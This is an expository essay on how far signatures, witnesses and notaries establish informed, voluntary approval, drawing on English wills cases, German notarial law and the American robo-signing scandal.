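# Whether formal sign-off procedures assure informed human approval of high-stakes decisions

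## What a sign-off is supposed to prove

A sign-off is a recorded formal act, usually a signature, by which a named person approves a decision. Property deeds, loan agreements, wills and surgical consent forms all end in one. Companies and governments also use sign-offs for many decisions, such as when an engineer certifies a bridge, a regulator licenses a drug or an executive approves the release of an AI model. Law and custom require these acts to follow set procedures, called formalities, such as writing, signature, witnesses or a notary (an officer authorized by the state to certify documents). People who rely on a sign-off usually take it to mean that the signer knew what was at stake and agreed to the decision.

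In a hypothetical case, a bank holds a one-page guarantee signed and dated in a woman's name. Under it, she must repay an $80,000 bank loan if her brother's company fails to. If the handwriting is hers, the page is good evidence that she signed. It is much weaker evidence that the bank told her how close the company was to failing, that she understood she could lose her house, that her brother was not pressuring her, or that she was free to refuse. Yet if the bank sues, its lawyers will use that one page to answer all of these doubts.

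Someone who guarantees a loan gives personal consent, which is approval of what will be done to them or their property. A county engineer who certifies that a bridge may open gives official approval, which is an office-holder's approval of a decision that mainly affects others. The two look alike on paper but are justified differently. The guarantor may agree for a foolish reason, or for none, because the loss is hers to risk. The engineer may not, because the risk falls mainly on drivers. Drivers never see the certificate, and the engineer's signature cannot stand for their agreement. At best it shows that someone competent inspected the bridge on their behalf and would have kept it shut if the welds had been bad. The guarantor needs to understand what the loan could do to her own life, whereas the engineer needs to weigh evidence about risks to strangers.

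### From signature to informed approval

Both kinds of sign-off invite the same inference. Written out, it has five premises, one for each condition of informed approval:

1. Authenticity: the person named is the one who signed, and signed this document.
2. Disclosure: the facts that matter to the decision were before that person.
3. Understanding: the person grasped those facts and what they implied for the decision.
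4. Voluntariness: the person agreed without coercion, undue influence or pressure that removed the choice.
5. Power to refuse: the person could say no, and a no would have stopped or changed the decision.

Therefore the approval was informed.

Disclosure is easily confused with understanding, and freedom from pressure with the power to refuse. A bank can disclose everything to a guarantor in forty accurate pages and still leave her with no idea of her position. An engineer under no pressure to sign a bridge's certificate may still lack the power to refuse, because the bridge opened last week.

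The conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise held independently in 90% of cases, all five would hold in only about 59%. Real failures probably cluster, since a person rushed into signing has also had no time to read. Clustering would raise the joint figure somewhat, but it would also mean that the bad cases fail in several ways at once.

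### What the formalities are for

The standard account of why law demands formalities goes back to two American articles of 1941. Lon Fuller wrote about contracts in *Consideration and Form*, and Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson wrote about wills in *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers*. *Formalizing gratuitous and contractual transfers* (2014) compares the two function by function, and Hirsch notes there that neither cites the other. Fuller, Gulliver and Tilson all assumed that a formality needs a justification, because a rule that voids a document for a defect of form will sometimes defeat what its maker plainly wanted.

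Both gave formalities an evidentiary function, which is to supply reliable proof that the act took place and of its terms. If the brother's company collapses six years later, nobody has to remember the sum guaranteed. This supports authenticity directly. It also helps somewhat with disclosure, since the woman at least had the contents of the guarantee in front of her when she signed. But the document records the terms of her promise and may omit the fact that mattered most to her, the state of her brother's accounts.

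Fuller added a cautionary function. A seal or solemn signature gives an act "weightiness", a word Hirsch quotes from him, and so makes people stop before they commit themselves. A man who promises his niece a farm over dinner may think again when he has to press a seal into wax the next morning. According to Hirsch, Fuller wanted only to make people think twice and did not propose rules about what they may decide.

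Prompting the signer to reflect is the function that comes closest to ensuring understanding, but it still falls short because a person can reflect carefully on a clause she has misread. The effect may also wear off with repetition. In a 1933 article excerpted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Morris Cohen compared signing papers to shaking hands on a bargain and taking an oath of office, and remarked that ceremonies are, psychologically, habits. If he was right, an official signing her hundredth document of the month pauses much less than a young couple signing their first mortgage.

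Fuller's other addition was the channelling function. A form gives people a recognisable way to mark an act as legally binding, and it gives courts what he called "a simple and external test of enforceability". The peppercorn is the classic example. American contract law generally enforces a promise only if the person making it gets something in return, called consideration, but courts have not required it to be worth much. A Maine court wrote in 1839 that a cent or a peppercorn would do. Kennedy, in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (2000), explains that if consideration is a form of this kind, someone can make a promised gift binding by reciting a token exchange and actually handing the token over. Without that form, the promise would be unenforceable, however clear the intention behind it.

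Channelling helps to show that the signer meant the document to count and was not marking up a draft, which strengthens the premise of authenticity. It mostly benefits the document's readers. *Decoupling the Law of Will-Execution* (2014) distinguishes the benefit of a form, which lets one person communicate an intention effectively to a court, from the benefit of requiring everyone to use the same form, which lets courts sort documents quickly. Channelling does not show why the person signed. Gamage and Kedem, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argue that people who use a binding form do not necessarily want the option to exist. A sister may wish the bank's guarantee did not exist, yet sign it once it is in front of her because declining would look like a judgment on her brother.

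The protective function comes from Gulliver and Tilson; Fuller left it out. Requiring witnesses at the signing of a will makes it harder for a nephew to pressure a dying man into signing, so the signature is better evidence that he acted voluntarily. Gulliver and Tilson thought this function mattered only for the dying, whose illness may weaken their resistance. Other people can challenge the document once the pressure lifts, or revoke it if it is a will. The guarantor is healthy, so on their view she doesn't need this protection, but she cannot revoke her guarantee, and if her brother did bully her into signing, she will have to prove it in court without a neutral witness.

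Gulliver and Tilson also wrote of a "ritual" function, and later scholars disagree about what it was. *Decoupling the Law of Will-Execution* treats it as the cautionary function under another name, as does Crawford (2019) in *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century*. Hirsch matches it to the channelling function instead. The passages he quotes support his view, since Gulliver and Tilson worried that people talk casually about who will get what, and wanted a ceremony to separate such talk from "finality of intention". On that reading, the ritual shows a court that the signer had finished deciding, but not how well she had decided.

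John Langbein brought these ideas together in 1975, in *Substantial Compliance with the Wills Act*. His list of four functions (evidentiary, cautionary, protective and channelling) became the usual one. He proposed that a court faced with a defective will should ask whether the document had served those purposes anyway. The commentary to the Uniform Electronic Wills Act, a model statute for American states, still relies on the four functions. Sarji, a New York lawyer, reproduces its definitions. Under the definition of the protective function, the testator, the person making the will, "has capacity and is protected from undue influence, fraud, delusion and coercion". This makes a mistake common in this field by stating as fact what the theory gave only as a purpose. Witnesses may make coercion less likely, but they cannot give anyone mental capacity, and a court still needs evidence of capacity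 beyond their presence.

No function on Langbein's list addresses the power to refuse, probably because the theory was developed for private promises and wills, where nobody doubted that power. A man who declines to make a will leaves none, but when an official declines to sign, a deputy may sign in her place.

None of the four ensures understanding, either. Fuller's account of form, in the passage that Open Casebook reprints, helps explain why. He wrote that the objections a ceremony can remove relate to the manner in which someone makes a promise, not to its content or effect. Understanding concerns the content, and a seal works equally well whether or not the person making the promise has read it.

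Crawford goes further and argues that the traditional formalities of wills have never adequately served any of their stated purposes. In her view, their true purpose is to authenticate a document as the one the person executed and meant as a will. She finds the ceremony in a modern lawyer's office no more inherently reliable than an early Bavarian rule that a person conveying land had to hit a young boy on the side of the head. Part of her case is that disputes over mental capacity, fraud and duress continue despite the signatures and witnesses. That is weak support for so broad a claim, because nobody can count the frauds that a witness rule deterred. It is much harder to dispute her narrower claim that compliance with a formality is not adequate evidence that the formality achieved its purpose in the case at hand.

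### How much a signature adds

Glover (2016), in *Minimizing Probate-Error Risk*, offers a way to make that narrower claim precise. He treats the rules for executing a will as a binary classification test, like a pregnancy test. Courts cannot observe a dead person's intention, so they use compliance with the formalities as a proxy for it, just as a pregnancy test detects a hormone rather than an embryo. A false negative occurs when a court rejects a document that its maker intended as a will, and a false positive occurs when a court accepts one that its supposed maker did not intend as a will. Formalities cause similar errors in contract law. Murphy (2019), in *The Formality of Contractual Obligation*, points to the American rule requiring a written record for sales of goods worth $500 or more, which makes some well-considered agreements unenforceable.

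Glover's test is a test for intention. A signature is a poor test for understanding because nearly everybody signs, whether or not they understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank asks 1,000 people to sign a guarantee, and 600 of them understand it. If 98% of those who understand sign, and 95% of those who do not, the bank holds 968 signatures, 588 from people who understood and 380 from people who did not. Knowing that someone signed therefore raises the chance that they understood only from 60% to about 61%.

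Suppose the bank asks each of the 1,000 a question, such as how much they would owe if the company failed tomorrow. 90% of those who understand the guarantee answer correctly, and 30% of the others do so by luck. That makes 540 correct answers from people who understand and 120 from people who do not, so someone who answers correctly has a 540 in 660 chance, about 82%, of understanding the guarantee.

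The difference lies in the ratio between the two pass rates. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate among those who understand ÷ pass rate among those who do not).

The initial odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5. A signature multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, while the question multiplies them by 3. More signatures add little, because the bank would need about 35 to match one question even if each were independent evidence. Initials written by the same person on the same afternoon are not independent.

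A signature can even be slight evidence that the signer did not understand. The guarantee is risky, and people who see the risk may be less likely to sign. If the two rates are swapped, so that 95% of those who understand sign and 98% of the rest do, the probability that a signer understood drops to about 59%. If an official signs every file, whether or not she understands it, both rates are 100%. Their ratio is then exactly 1, and her signature gives an observer no evidence about whether she understood.

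The same signature is much stronger evidence of authenticity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bank is initially only 60% sure that the woman named on the page signed it. Her own signature would match the specimen on file 98% of the time, and a forger's would do so 5% of the time. A match then raises the bank's confidence from 60% to about 97%.

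## What witnesses to a will attest

In 1677 the English Statute of Frauds required "three or four credible witnesses" for a will of land. The Wills Act of 1837 set the number at two and, as Crawford explains, applied one rule to land and personal property. Courts have therefore had centuries to work out how much a witnessed signature proves. They have had to do so without the signer's help, because a court tests a will only after the testator has died, sometimes decades after the signing. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a review by the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, notes that fraud and forgery are not unusual in wills cases. The culprit is more often a relative, friend or carer than a stranger.

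### The signing

Suppose a widow types a will that leaves her house to her niece, and asks two neighbours to come round on a Sunday afternoon. Under section 9 of the *Wills Act 1837*, her will is valid only if it meets four requirements:

1. The will is in writing, and she has signed it, or someone else has signed it for her in her presence and at her direction.
2. It appears that she intended her signature to give effect to the will.
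3. She signs, or acknowledges a signature she made earlier, while both neighbours are present together.
4. Each neighbour attests and signs the will in her presence, or acknowledges a signature already on it. The neighbours need not watch each other do this.

Witnesses to a will can swear only that the testator signed the document, or told them that the signature on it was hers, and that they were both in the room. The Gazette, the UK's official public record, advises that they need not know what the will contains but must know that it is a will. The second requirement seems stricter than the *Wills Act 1837*. Section 13 of the Act makes a properly executed will valid without any further "publication", the old term for a testator's declaration to the witnesses that the document is her will. New York still requires that declaration.

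Section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 does not require witnesses to ask a widow whether she remembers that she has a son, or whether her niece told her what to write. Under section 14, a will remains valid even if a witness is incompetent to prove that it was signed. It is also unclear what "attests" adds to "signs". The Law Commission raised this question in a consultation paper, and the peer-reviewed article *Testing Times for Attestation* discussed it. The Commission eventually decided to keep the attestation requirement, according to Nelsons' *The Law Commissioner’s Update To The Wills Act 1837*.

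Courts infer much more from a will than the neighbours who witnessed it could tell them. If the will looks properly executed and nothing suggests otherwise, a court presumes that it was, so nobody may ever question the neighbours. If its terms also look rational, the court presumes that the widow had the mental capacity to make it. Anyone who objects must raise a real doubt about her capacity, and the person relying on the will must then prove it. Mr Justice Briggs set out these steps in 2010, and the judgment in *Victoria Elizabeth Copley v Daniel Brent Winter* reproduces the passage. The Court of Appeal held in *Gill v Woodall and Others* (2010) that if a solicitor prepared a will and read it over to the person making it, there is "a very strong presumption" that it represents that person's intentions.

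Because of these presumptions, families don't have to prove that every relative who left a will was of sound mind. The presumptions are probably right most of the time, since most people who make wills are mentally capable of doing so. The neighbours would have signed for a confused widow nearly as readily as for a lucid one, so their signatures barely change the odds that she was lucid. The solicitor's reading of the will aloud is better evidence, because it at least presented the contents to her.

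### Why a witness cannot inherit

If the niece is one of the two witnesses, the will remains valid but she loses the house. Section 15 of the *Wills Act 1837* cancels any gift to a witness or a witness's spouse, but the witness can still testify about the signing. The rule serves the protective function that Gulliver and Tilson described. Anyone who wants to pressure the widow into signing must bring in two people who gain nothing from the will and who may later tell a court what they saw.

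The rule against gifts to witnesses is blunt because it applies whether or not anybody exerted pressure. It takes the house from a devoted niece who signs as a witness to help, but not from one who bullied the testator and did not sign. Parliament softened the rule in the *Wills Act 1968*, which lets a witness keep her gift if two other people who do not benefit also witnessed the will. The Law Commission would go further and let a court save a gift to a witness where her conduct makes that just and reasonable.

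The Commission would also close two gaps. Currently, the niece's live-in boyfriend can witness the will without her losing the house, and a beneficiary can sign the will on the widow's behalf and still inherit. Neither change would affect the niece in the kitchen. A challenger would still have to prove that she unduly influenced the widow, which the Commission considers too difficult because the pressure usually happens in private and the victim is dead. It wants to let courts infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it.

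### Genuine wishes that fail on form

In 1969 an English judge refused to admit Charles Groffman's will to probate, the court process that gives a will effect, although he said he was satisfied that it represented Groffman's intentions. He refused because the two witnesses had not been present together. Groffman had already signed the will when he had two guests witness it at his home one evening. One guest went with him to the dining room, signed and returned to the lounge. The second then came in and did the same.

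In another case, Hellen and Vasil Pavlinko signed each other's wills by mistake. They were immigrants to the United States who spoke little English, and a lawyer who spoke their language had drawn up matching wills for them. Each will left everything to the other spouse, and then to Hellen's brother. The couple signed in front of the lawyer and his assistant. In 1959 a Pennsylvania court held that neither had made a valid will, although, as *Decoupling the Law of Will-Execution* recounts, nobody disputed what they had wanted.

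The same accident happened to Alfred and Maureen Rawlings in England on 17 May 1999, when their solicitor handed each of them the other's draft. Nobody noticed the swap when Mrs Rawlings died in 2003 and her husband inherited everything, and it emerged only after he died in August 2006. His will was supposed to leave about £70,000 to Terry Marley. The couple's two sons, who would inherit if the will failed, challenged it and won in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. Both courts held that the document did not satisfy section 9.

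The UK Supreme Court, in *Marley v Rawlings* (2014), unanimously reversed the lower courts. Mr Rawlings had signed in front of two witnesses and had intended the document to take effect as his will, which the justices held was enough to satisfy section 9. They then rectified the will by replacing its typed text with the text his wife had signed. A court may rectify a will that contains a "clerical error", and the justices read the phrase broadly enough to include a slip in routine office work such as organising a signing. Goodwin and Granger (2015), in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, describe the decision as widening judges' power to correct wills.

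The decision gave effect to Mr Rawlings's wishes, but it also showed how little section 9 requires a signer to know. He had signed the will written for his wife, which left everything to him. According to the New Law Journal (2017), Lord Neuberger accepted that Mr Rawlings plainly lacked full knowledge and approval of the will, but was not persuaded that it breached section 9. On that view, a testator can satisfy every formality while mistaken about which document he is signing. The two witnesses could have done everything the Act required of them without learning of the mistake.

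### Good form and an incapable testator

Courts examine the testator's mind separately from the form of the will, and they require both capacity and "knowledge and approval". Capacity is the ability to make the decision. Under a test from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), the testator must be able to understand that she is making a will, what it will do, the extent of her property, and who has a claim on her. No mental disorder may distort her judgment of these things. Knowledge and approval means that she actually understood the contents of this will and their effect, and intended them. For example, a lucid woman who signs the wrong document has capacity, but she does not know and approve its contents.

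Mr Justice Briggs set out the presumptions in *Key v Key* (2010), where the will failed on both counts. The testator was 89. *The golden rule survives*, by Humphreys & Co, says his wife of 65 years had died no more than a week before he gave instructions for the will. According to the Australian law firm Bartier Perry, his doctor found him extremely distressed four days after her death and was worried about his making decisions. Two psychiatrists agreed that he already had some cognitive impairment, though not enough by itself to remove his capacity.

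Mental Health Law Online's *Key v Key* records the judge's holding that depression, including depression caused by bereavement, is more likely to damage the power to decide than the power to comprehend. Such incapacity can be hard to detect when a will is signed. A grieving man might list his property and his children correctly and still be unable to weigh one child's claim against another's. Two neighbours who watched him sign would have no reason to object. Even a question about the document's contents, like the one the bank might ask its guarantor, could miss the problem.

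New Law Journal's *Perrins v Holland* (2010) reports that the Court of Appeal confirmed an older rule about testators who decline between giving instructions and signing. Their wills can be valid if the document expresses wishes they held while they had full capacity. This is humane to a dying person whose solicitor is slow to prepare the will, but it means that two witnesses may properly watch someone sign a will that he can no longer fully understand.

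### The golden rule

In *Kenward v Adams* (1975), Mr Justice Templeman suggested that when a testator is old or has been seriously ill, a solicitor should arrange for a doctor to witness or approve the will. The doctor should first confirm the testator's capacity and understanding, and should record the examination and its findings. Two years later, Templeman called this the "one golden rule which should always be observed". A neighbour who witnesses a will confirms only that the testator signed it, while a doctor who follows the rule also gives a professional opinion about the testator's mind.

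In *Key v Key*, the Law Society Gazette reports, Mr Justice Briggs nevertheless said that following the rule does not guarantee that a will is valid, and that failing to follow it does not show that the will is invalid. No doctor's opinion had been obtained in that case, and the will failed. In *Carr and others v Beaven and others* (2008), the court upheld a will made without one because it found clear evidence of capacity and rational reasons for the testator's choices. It dismissed complaints about the lack of a medical opinion as crying over spilled milk.

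In *Hinton and Another v Leigh and Another* (2009), a man signed a document revoking his will after a test had suggested moderate dementia. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, the drafter had not arranged for a doctor to approve the document. The court held the revocation invalid on the medical evidence but found no undue influence.

A doctor's approval can also be wrong. Park Square Barristers cite *Ritchie v Joslin* (2009) to show that even a doctor who knows a patient well may miss a delusion that sounds reasonable. For example, if a woman says her son steals from her, a doctor who has never met the son cannot tell whether it is true. In *Burns v Burns* (2016), where the solicitor had never heard of the golden rule, the Court of Appeal approved a textbook's statement that the rule is "not a touchstone of validity".

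If courts required compliance with the rule, they would defeat the wills of capable people who never saw a doctor, and if they treated compliance as conclusive, a mistaken doctor could settle a question that belongs to the judge. But a medical examination when the will is made provides evidence that is hard to obtain later. Mr Justice Briggs said the failure to obtain one had "greatly increased the difficulties" in *Key v Key*. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re Templeman deceased* reproduces a judicial warning that courts should be cautious about experts who give an opinion after the event, especially those who never met the testator. According to the solicitors Ridley & Hall, Templeman himself did not follow the rule when he changed his will in 2008, at the age of 88, and his son challenged that will after his death.

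The Law Commission wants to replace the rule with a code of practice on assessing capacity, which anyone who prepares wills professionally would have to take into account. It also wants to replace the *Banks v Goodfellow* test with the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which someone lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain, use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. The "use or weigh" criterion fits the bereaved widower in *Key v Key* better than a test mainly about understanding.

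### How strictly to enforce the form

The judges who rejected Groffman's will and the Pavlinkos' wills applied strict compliance, under which any formal defect, however minor, voids a will even if the testator's wishes are plain. The majority in the Pavlinko case feared that making exceptions to achieve justice in particular cases would lead to "countless fraudulent claims". Strict compliance also makes courts unlikely to accept a document that was not meant as a will, because few people write out such a document, sign it and assemble two witnesses without intending to make a will.

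*Decoupling the Law of Will-Execution* quotes a leading American casebook that makes that last point only about a competent person who is not subject to undue influence, duress or fraud. Strict compliance is good evidence that such a person meant to make a will, but poor evidence that the testator met those conditions.

Under Langbein's alternative, substantial compliance, a court would uphold a defective will that expresses the testator's intent and comes close enough to the statutory form. Groffman's will would probably qualify, since two witnesses signed it in the same room within minutes of each other. A will with no witnesses is harder to uphold. Crawford cites a 2003 New Jersey decision that refused probate to a will that its maker had signed before a notary but without witnesses.

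New Jersey later adopted the more forgiving harmless error rule, which drops the question about form. Under the version in the Uniform Probate Code, another model statute for American states, a court may accept a defective will if there is clear and convincing evidence that its maker intended it as a will. Crawford argues that this intention should be the only requirement. She is concerned about people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Law Commission also observes that homemade wills are more likely to break the rules.

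Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 defective wills reach court and 90 of them are genuine. Strict compliance rejects all 100. If judges applying harmless error accept 80 of the genuine wills and one of the ten false ones, they defeat only ten people's genuine wishes. On these figures harmless error is far better. It would look worse if it encouraged many more forgeries by people who could never have found two witnesses, as the Pavlinko majority feared.

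The Law Commission reports that similar powers work successfully in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, without a disproportionate rise in litigation. This addresses the concern about more disputes better than the concern about fraud, because a successful forgery causes no dispute. Hearings are also expensive. In *Marley v Rawlings*, the justices noted that taking the legal costs out of the £70,000 estate would have left Mr Marley with nothing, and they ordered the negligent solicitor's insurers to pay most of them. When the mistake is the will-maker's own, the family has no insurer to cover the costs.

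The Commission recommends a dispensing power, which would let a court treat any record of the testator's wishes as a valid will despite formal defects, including a computer file, a video or a sound recording. The court would have to be satisfied that the wishes were clear and genuine and had not changed by the time of death. A court could probably have used this power to uphold Groffman's will. The power alone would not have corrected the Rawlingses' wills, because their defect was in the text, and the Commission leaves such cases to rectification.

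### Video witnesses and electronic wills

During the Covid-19 pandemic Parliament relaxed the rule that witnesses must be in the room. For wills made from 31 January 2020 to 31 January 2024, "presence" in section 9 includes presence by videoconference. The law firm Macfarlanes warns in *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026) that some people may not know the relaxation has ended and may still be using video witnesses, which would make their wills invalid.

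A neighbour who witnesses a widow's will by video call can see her face and watch her sign almost as well as one sitting beside her, but cannot see a niece standing behind the laptop. Video therefore preserves most of a witness's value as evidence that the signature is authentic, but loses some of their value as evidence that she signed voluntarily. If someone records the call, a court could see more of the widow's manner than the neighbour could remember ten years later.

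The Law Commission recommends allowing video witnessing again, but only for electronic wills. It would make these as valid as paper wills if the testator uses a "reliable system", which must link each signature to the person who made it, distinguish the will from copies, and protect it against unauthorised changes or destruction. These safeguards concern the document's authenticity or safekeeping. The Commission concluded that electronic wills can also prompt careful thought and protect testators from undue influence, but those benefits would have to come from the witnesses or from the way the software takes a testator through her choices, not from tamper-proofing.

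None of the proposals is yet law. The government missed the May 2026 deadline, set by an agreed protocol, for a full response to the Commission. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records that the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons on 30 June that the government would respond "in due course". In October the chair of a House of Lords committee wrote to her that "the course is now due". She replied that work was "actively progressing" and that a formal response would come "as soon as possible", as Rose (2026) reported on 25 November in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*.

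More than a dozen American states allow electronic wills in some form, and New York's statute takes effect in June 2027, according to National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026). The article states that electronic wills are invalid in England and Wales, but the Law Commission considers the position under the 1837 Act unclear. Macfarlanes expects a working system to be some years away even if the government commits to one now, because courts or regulations would still have to settle what counts as reliable.

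## Notaries who check identity and notaries who give advice

A notary seems a more reliable witness than two neighbours, because notaries hold a public office and can lose it for misconduct. But "notarisation" refers to two very different procedures. An American notary checks who is signing a document. A German notary, like notaries in most countries whose law derives from Roman law, is a lawyer in public office who reads the document aloud to the parties and explains its legal effect before they sign.

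### What an American notary checks

Suppose a retired teacher in Fresno wants to give her house to her son. He downloads a deed, fills it in and drives her to a notary. The notary will take an acknowledgment, her declaration that she signed the deed for the purpose stated in it. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), a model statute for American states, she must appear in person. The notary must determine that the signature is hers and that she is who she claims to be, either from earlier dealings with her or from evidence such as a passport or driving licence. She can acknowledge a signature already on the deed, so she may have signed it the night before with her son beside her.

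The notary then completes a certificate, signs it and stamps it with a seal. The California Secretary of State's *Notary Public Handbook* (2025) describes the state's additional precautions. The notary must keep the seal locked away and record every act in a journal, including details of the identity document. For a deed, the teacher must also leave her right thumbprint in the journal. A notary who wilfully certifies a material fact they know to be false commits a crime and risks a civil penalty of up to $10,000. These measures make the certificate strong evidence of authenticity. An impostor trying to steal the teacher's house would need a convincing false licence and would have to leave a thumbprint.

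The other common act is the sworn statement, or affidavit. If the teacher later has a boundary dispute, she might sign a statement that her fence has stood in the same place since 1985. The notary checks her identity in the same way, but she must also swear that the statement is true. In California, she must sign in front of the notary after taking an oath such as "Do you swear or affirm that the statements in this document are true?" The notary certifies that she swore to the statement, but the teacher is responsible for its truth and can be prosecuted for perjury if she lies.

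Neither act requires the notary to assess the document's contents. According to the California Secretary of State, a 2014 law requires a certificate of acknowledgment to carry a boxed notice that the notary "verifies only the identity" of the signer, and not the document's truthfulness, accuracy or validity. The standard certificate for sworn statements carries the same notice. A California notary also may not explain the document. If the teacher asks whether she could get the house back after falling out with her son, the notary must decline to answer and refer her to a lawyer. Her question suggests that she does not understand the deed, but the notary may still complete the acknowledgment.

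The notary's role in assessing capacity and voluntariness is less clear. The Uniform Law Commission says personal appearance is required so that the notary can verify the signer's identity and assess whether she is competent and signing knowingly and voluntarily. Of these two checks, the model statute makes only the first a duty. A notary who is not satisfied on the second may refuse to act, but the official commentary says the notary has no duty to make a determination. By signing the certificate, the notary certifies compliance with the sections on conflicts of interest, identity and personal appearance, but not the section on capacity and voluntariness.

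A notary who notices that the teacher is frightened and sends her home has protected her, but a completed certificate is poor evidence that the notary looked for fear. If notaries turned away 10% of people signing under pressure and 1% of everyone else (invented figures), a certificate would multiply the odds that the signer was willing by only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90).

### What a German notary adds

If the teacher lived in Dresden, she could not give her house away using a downloaded form. German law requires a notary to record dealings in land (*Beurkundung*), and that notary serves both mother and son. The Bundesnotarkammer, the federal chamber of notaries, quotes the governing statute, which describes the notary as "an independent and impartial guide for the parties concerned".

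Section 17 of the *Beurkundungsgesetz*, the statute on notarial recording, sets out the notary's main duties. A course script from the Deutsche Anwaltakademie, which trains lawyers, lists them as establishing what the parties want, clarifying the facts, explaining the legal effect and recording the parties' declarations correctly. In the teacher's case, a conscientious notary would ask where she expects to live after the gift. If she expects to stay in the house, the notary can explain that her son will be free to sell it, and can add a right of residence to the deed. An American notary who offered the same help would be practising law without a licence.

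The parties must then hear the record read aloud in the notary's presence, approve it and sign it by hand, under section 13 of the original bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. Under another provision of the bill, if a party is seriously ill, the notary should record the illness and any findings about that person's capacity, much as a doctor should for a will under the English golden rule.

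This procedure supports disclosure by presenting the deed's contents to the signer, and understanding by giving her a neutral expert to question, but it ensures neither. A thirty-page deed with 300 words to the page takes an hour to read aloud at 150 words a minute. A notary who reads at 250 words a minute finishes in 36 minutes and has still read it aloud. The parties can interrupt, but a first-time buyer who is confused by page four may not know what to ask.

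Some of the text may never be read. Sellers of new flats often put long standard terms into a separate notarised document, to which each sale contract refers. The Deutscher Bundestag's research service explains that the notary need not read this document aloud if the parties declare that they know its contents and waive the reading. The procedure then relies on the buyer's own declaration, which he can make without having opened the document.

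The law also enforces these steps unequally. *Beurkundungsrecht*, a textbook for notaries' staff from Berliner Hochschule für Technik, states that breaching a mandatory rule of recording can make the whole transaction void. Reading the record aloud is mandatory, because the statute says it "must" be read. Section 17 says only that the notary "should" explain, so a notary who explains badly may have to pay damages, but the contract normally stands. This difference is understandable, because a court can establish whether a reading took place far more easily than whether an explanation was good enough. But the most severe sanction therefore applies to a step that a notary can complete even if the signer understands nothing.

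### Two weeks with the draft

By 2002 German legislators had concluded that the notary's explanation often came too late. Buyers booked appointments at short notice and arrived without having read the contract. Some learned only in the notary's office that the notary would not look into the questions that mattered most to them, and by then they were reluctant to call off the deal. Parliament therefore amended section 17 so that a consumer buying land or a flat from a business should normally have the text two weeks before the appointment. *Verbraucherschutz durch Notarinnen und Notare* (2013), a University of Münster report by the Forschungsstelle Anwalts- und Notarrecht, explains that the notary has had to supply the text since a reform in 2013. It connects the subject with *Schrottimmobilien* ("junk properties"), a German name for bad flats sold to inexperienced investors.

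The Bundesgerichtshof, in *Urteil III ZR 292/14* (2015), decided how strictly the rule applies. On 14 October 2006 a man bought a flat for €107,590 under a contract he first saw at the notary's office. The contract recorded that the notary had told him about the two-week period, and that he had waived it and insisted on signing at once. It also allowed him to withdraw until 20 November. He viewed the flat for the first time on 11 November, signed a note that it was in order, paid and became the registered owner. He later sued the notary for the full price, offering to hand over the flat in return. Two lower courts rejected his claim. The appeal court reasoned that a right to withdraw for more than five weeks protected him at least as well as having a draft for two weeks.

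The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, disagreed. It held that the buyer's waiver had no effect and that the notary should have refused to record the contract, whatever the parties wanted. The judges reasoned that a salesman who can rush someone into buying a flat can also rush him into giving up the two weeks. The same argument could be made against every clause in which a signer confirms that he has read, understood and freely accepted the rest of a document.

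The judges also explained why a right to withdraw is a poor substitute for time beforehand. A buyer with a draft can ask questions and request changes, but once he has signed, he can only keep the whole contract or abandon it. By then he is already bound, may have to pay for the recording, must overcome a reluctance to back out and risks missing the deadline. He can also use the time before signing to look into matters the notary does not check. Notaries are generally not responsible for economic, tax or structural questions, so a buyer can understand every clause and still not know that the flat is worth half the price.

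The notary could still escape liability by proving that the buyer would have signed the same contract two weeks later, and the court sent the case back for the lower court to decide that question. It told the lower court to consider that he had not withdrawn even after seeing the flat. This is evidence against the idea that time alone would have protected him, since he had the contract for weeks and still went ahead.

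This system costs more than a simple identity check because the parties pay a lawyer to prepare and read the deed. It also makes an eager buyer wait. Bender, who works for the federal chamber of notaries, and the chamber's president argue that notaries save money overall, because neutral advice at the start lowers transaction costs and prevents later lawsuits. The argument is plausible, since correcting a clause in a draft is cheaper than litigating it, but both authors have an interest in it. Comparing lawsuits in Germany and America would not settle the matter, because the two countries also differ in their courts, land registers and insurance. The expense is easier to justify for a one-time house purchase than for paperwork that a company produces by the thousand.

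### The robo-signers

American mortgage companies showed in 2010 what can happen to sworn statements made at that volume. In many states a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home, and it often proves the debt with an affidavit from an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan.

Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for the lender GMAC. In a June 2010 deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) for a case in Maine, he said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. Neither he nor his team verified the information in them, and he did not sign in front of a notary. The ABA Journal reported that 10,000 documents a month would have left him a minute and a half for each, a figure that assumes a long working month of 250 hours.

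More than one company did this. Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed documents for Chase, testified in a Florida case that she had no personal knowledge of their contents, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Such an affidavit presents second-hand assurance to a judge as if it were first-hand.

A judge reading one of Stephan's affidavits had two signatures to rely on. Stephan's implied that he had checked the loan file, and the notary's implied that Stephan had sworn to the affidavit in person, but he had done neither. Many of the borrowers had probably missed payments, so many of the affidavits may have been accurate by luck. But the judge could not tell which ones were, which is the reason for requiring personal knowledge.

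Proper notarisation would not have made Stephan read the files. The notary would have confirmed his identity, heard him swear, and correctly notarised a false statement. But it would have slowed him down. At one minute per oath, 8,000 documents would have taken 133 hours, most of a working month, with a notary present throughout. That notary could have been a company employee. The Uniform Law Commission's model statute bars notaries from acting where they have a direct beneficial interest in a document, but its commentary does not count a salary from the company that wants the document notarised as such an interest.

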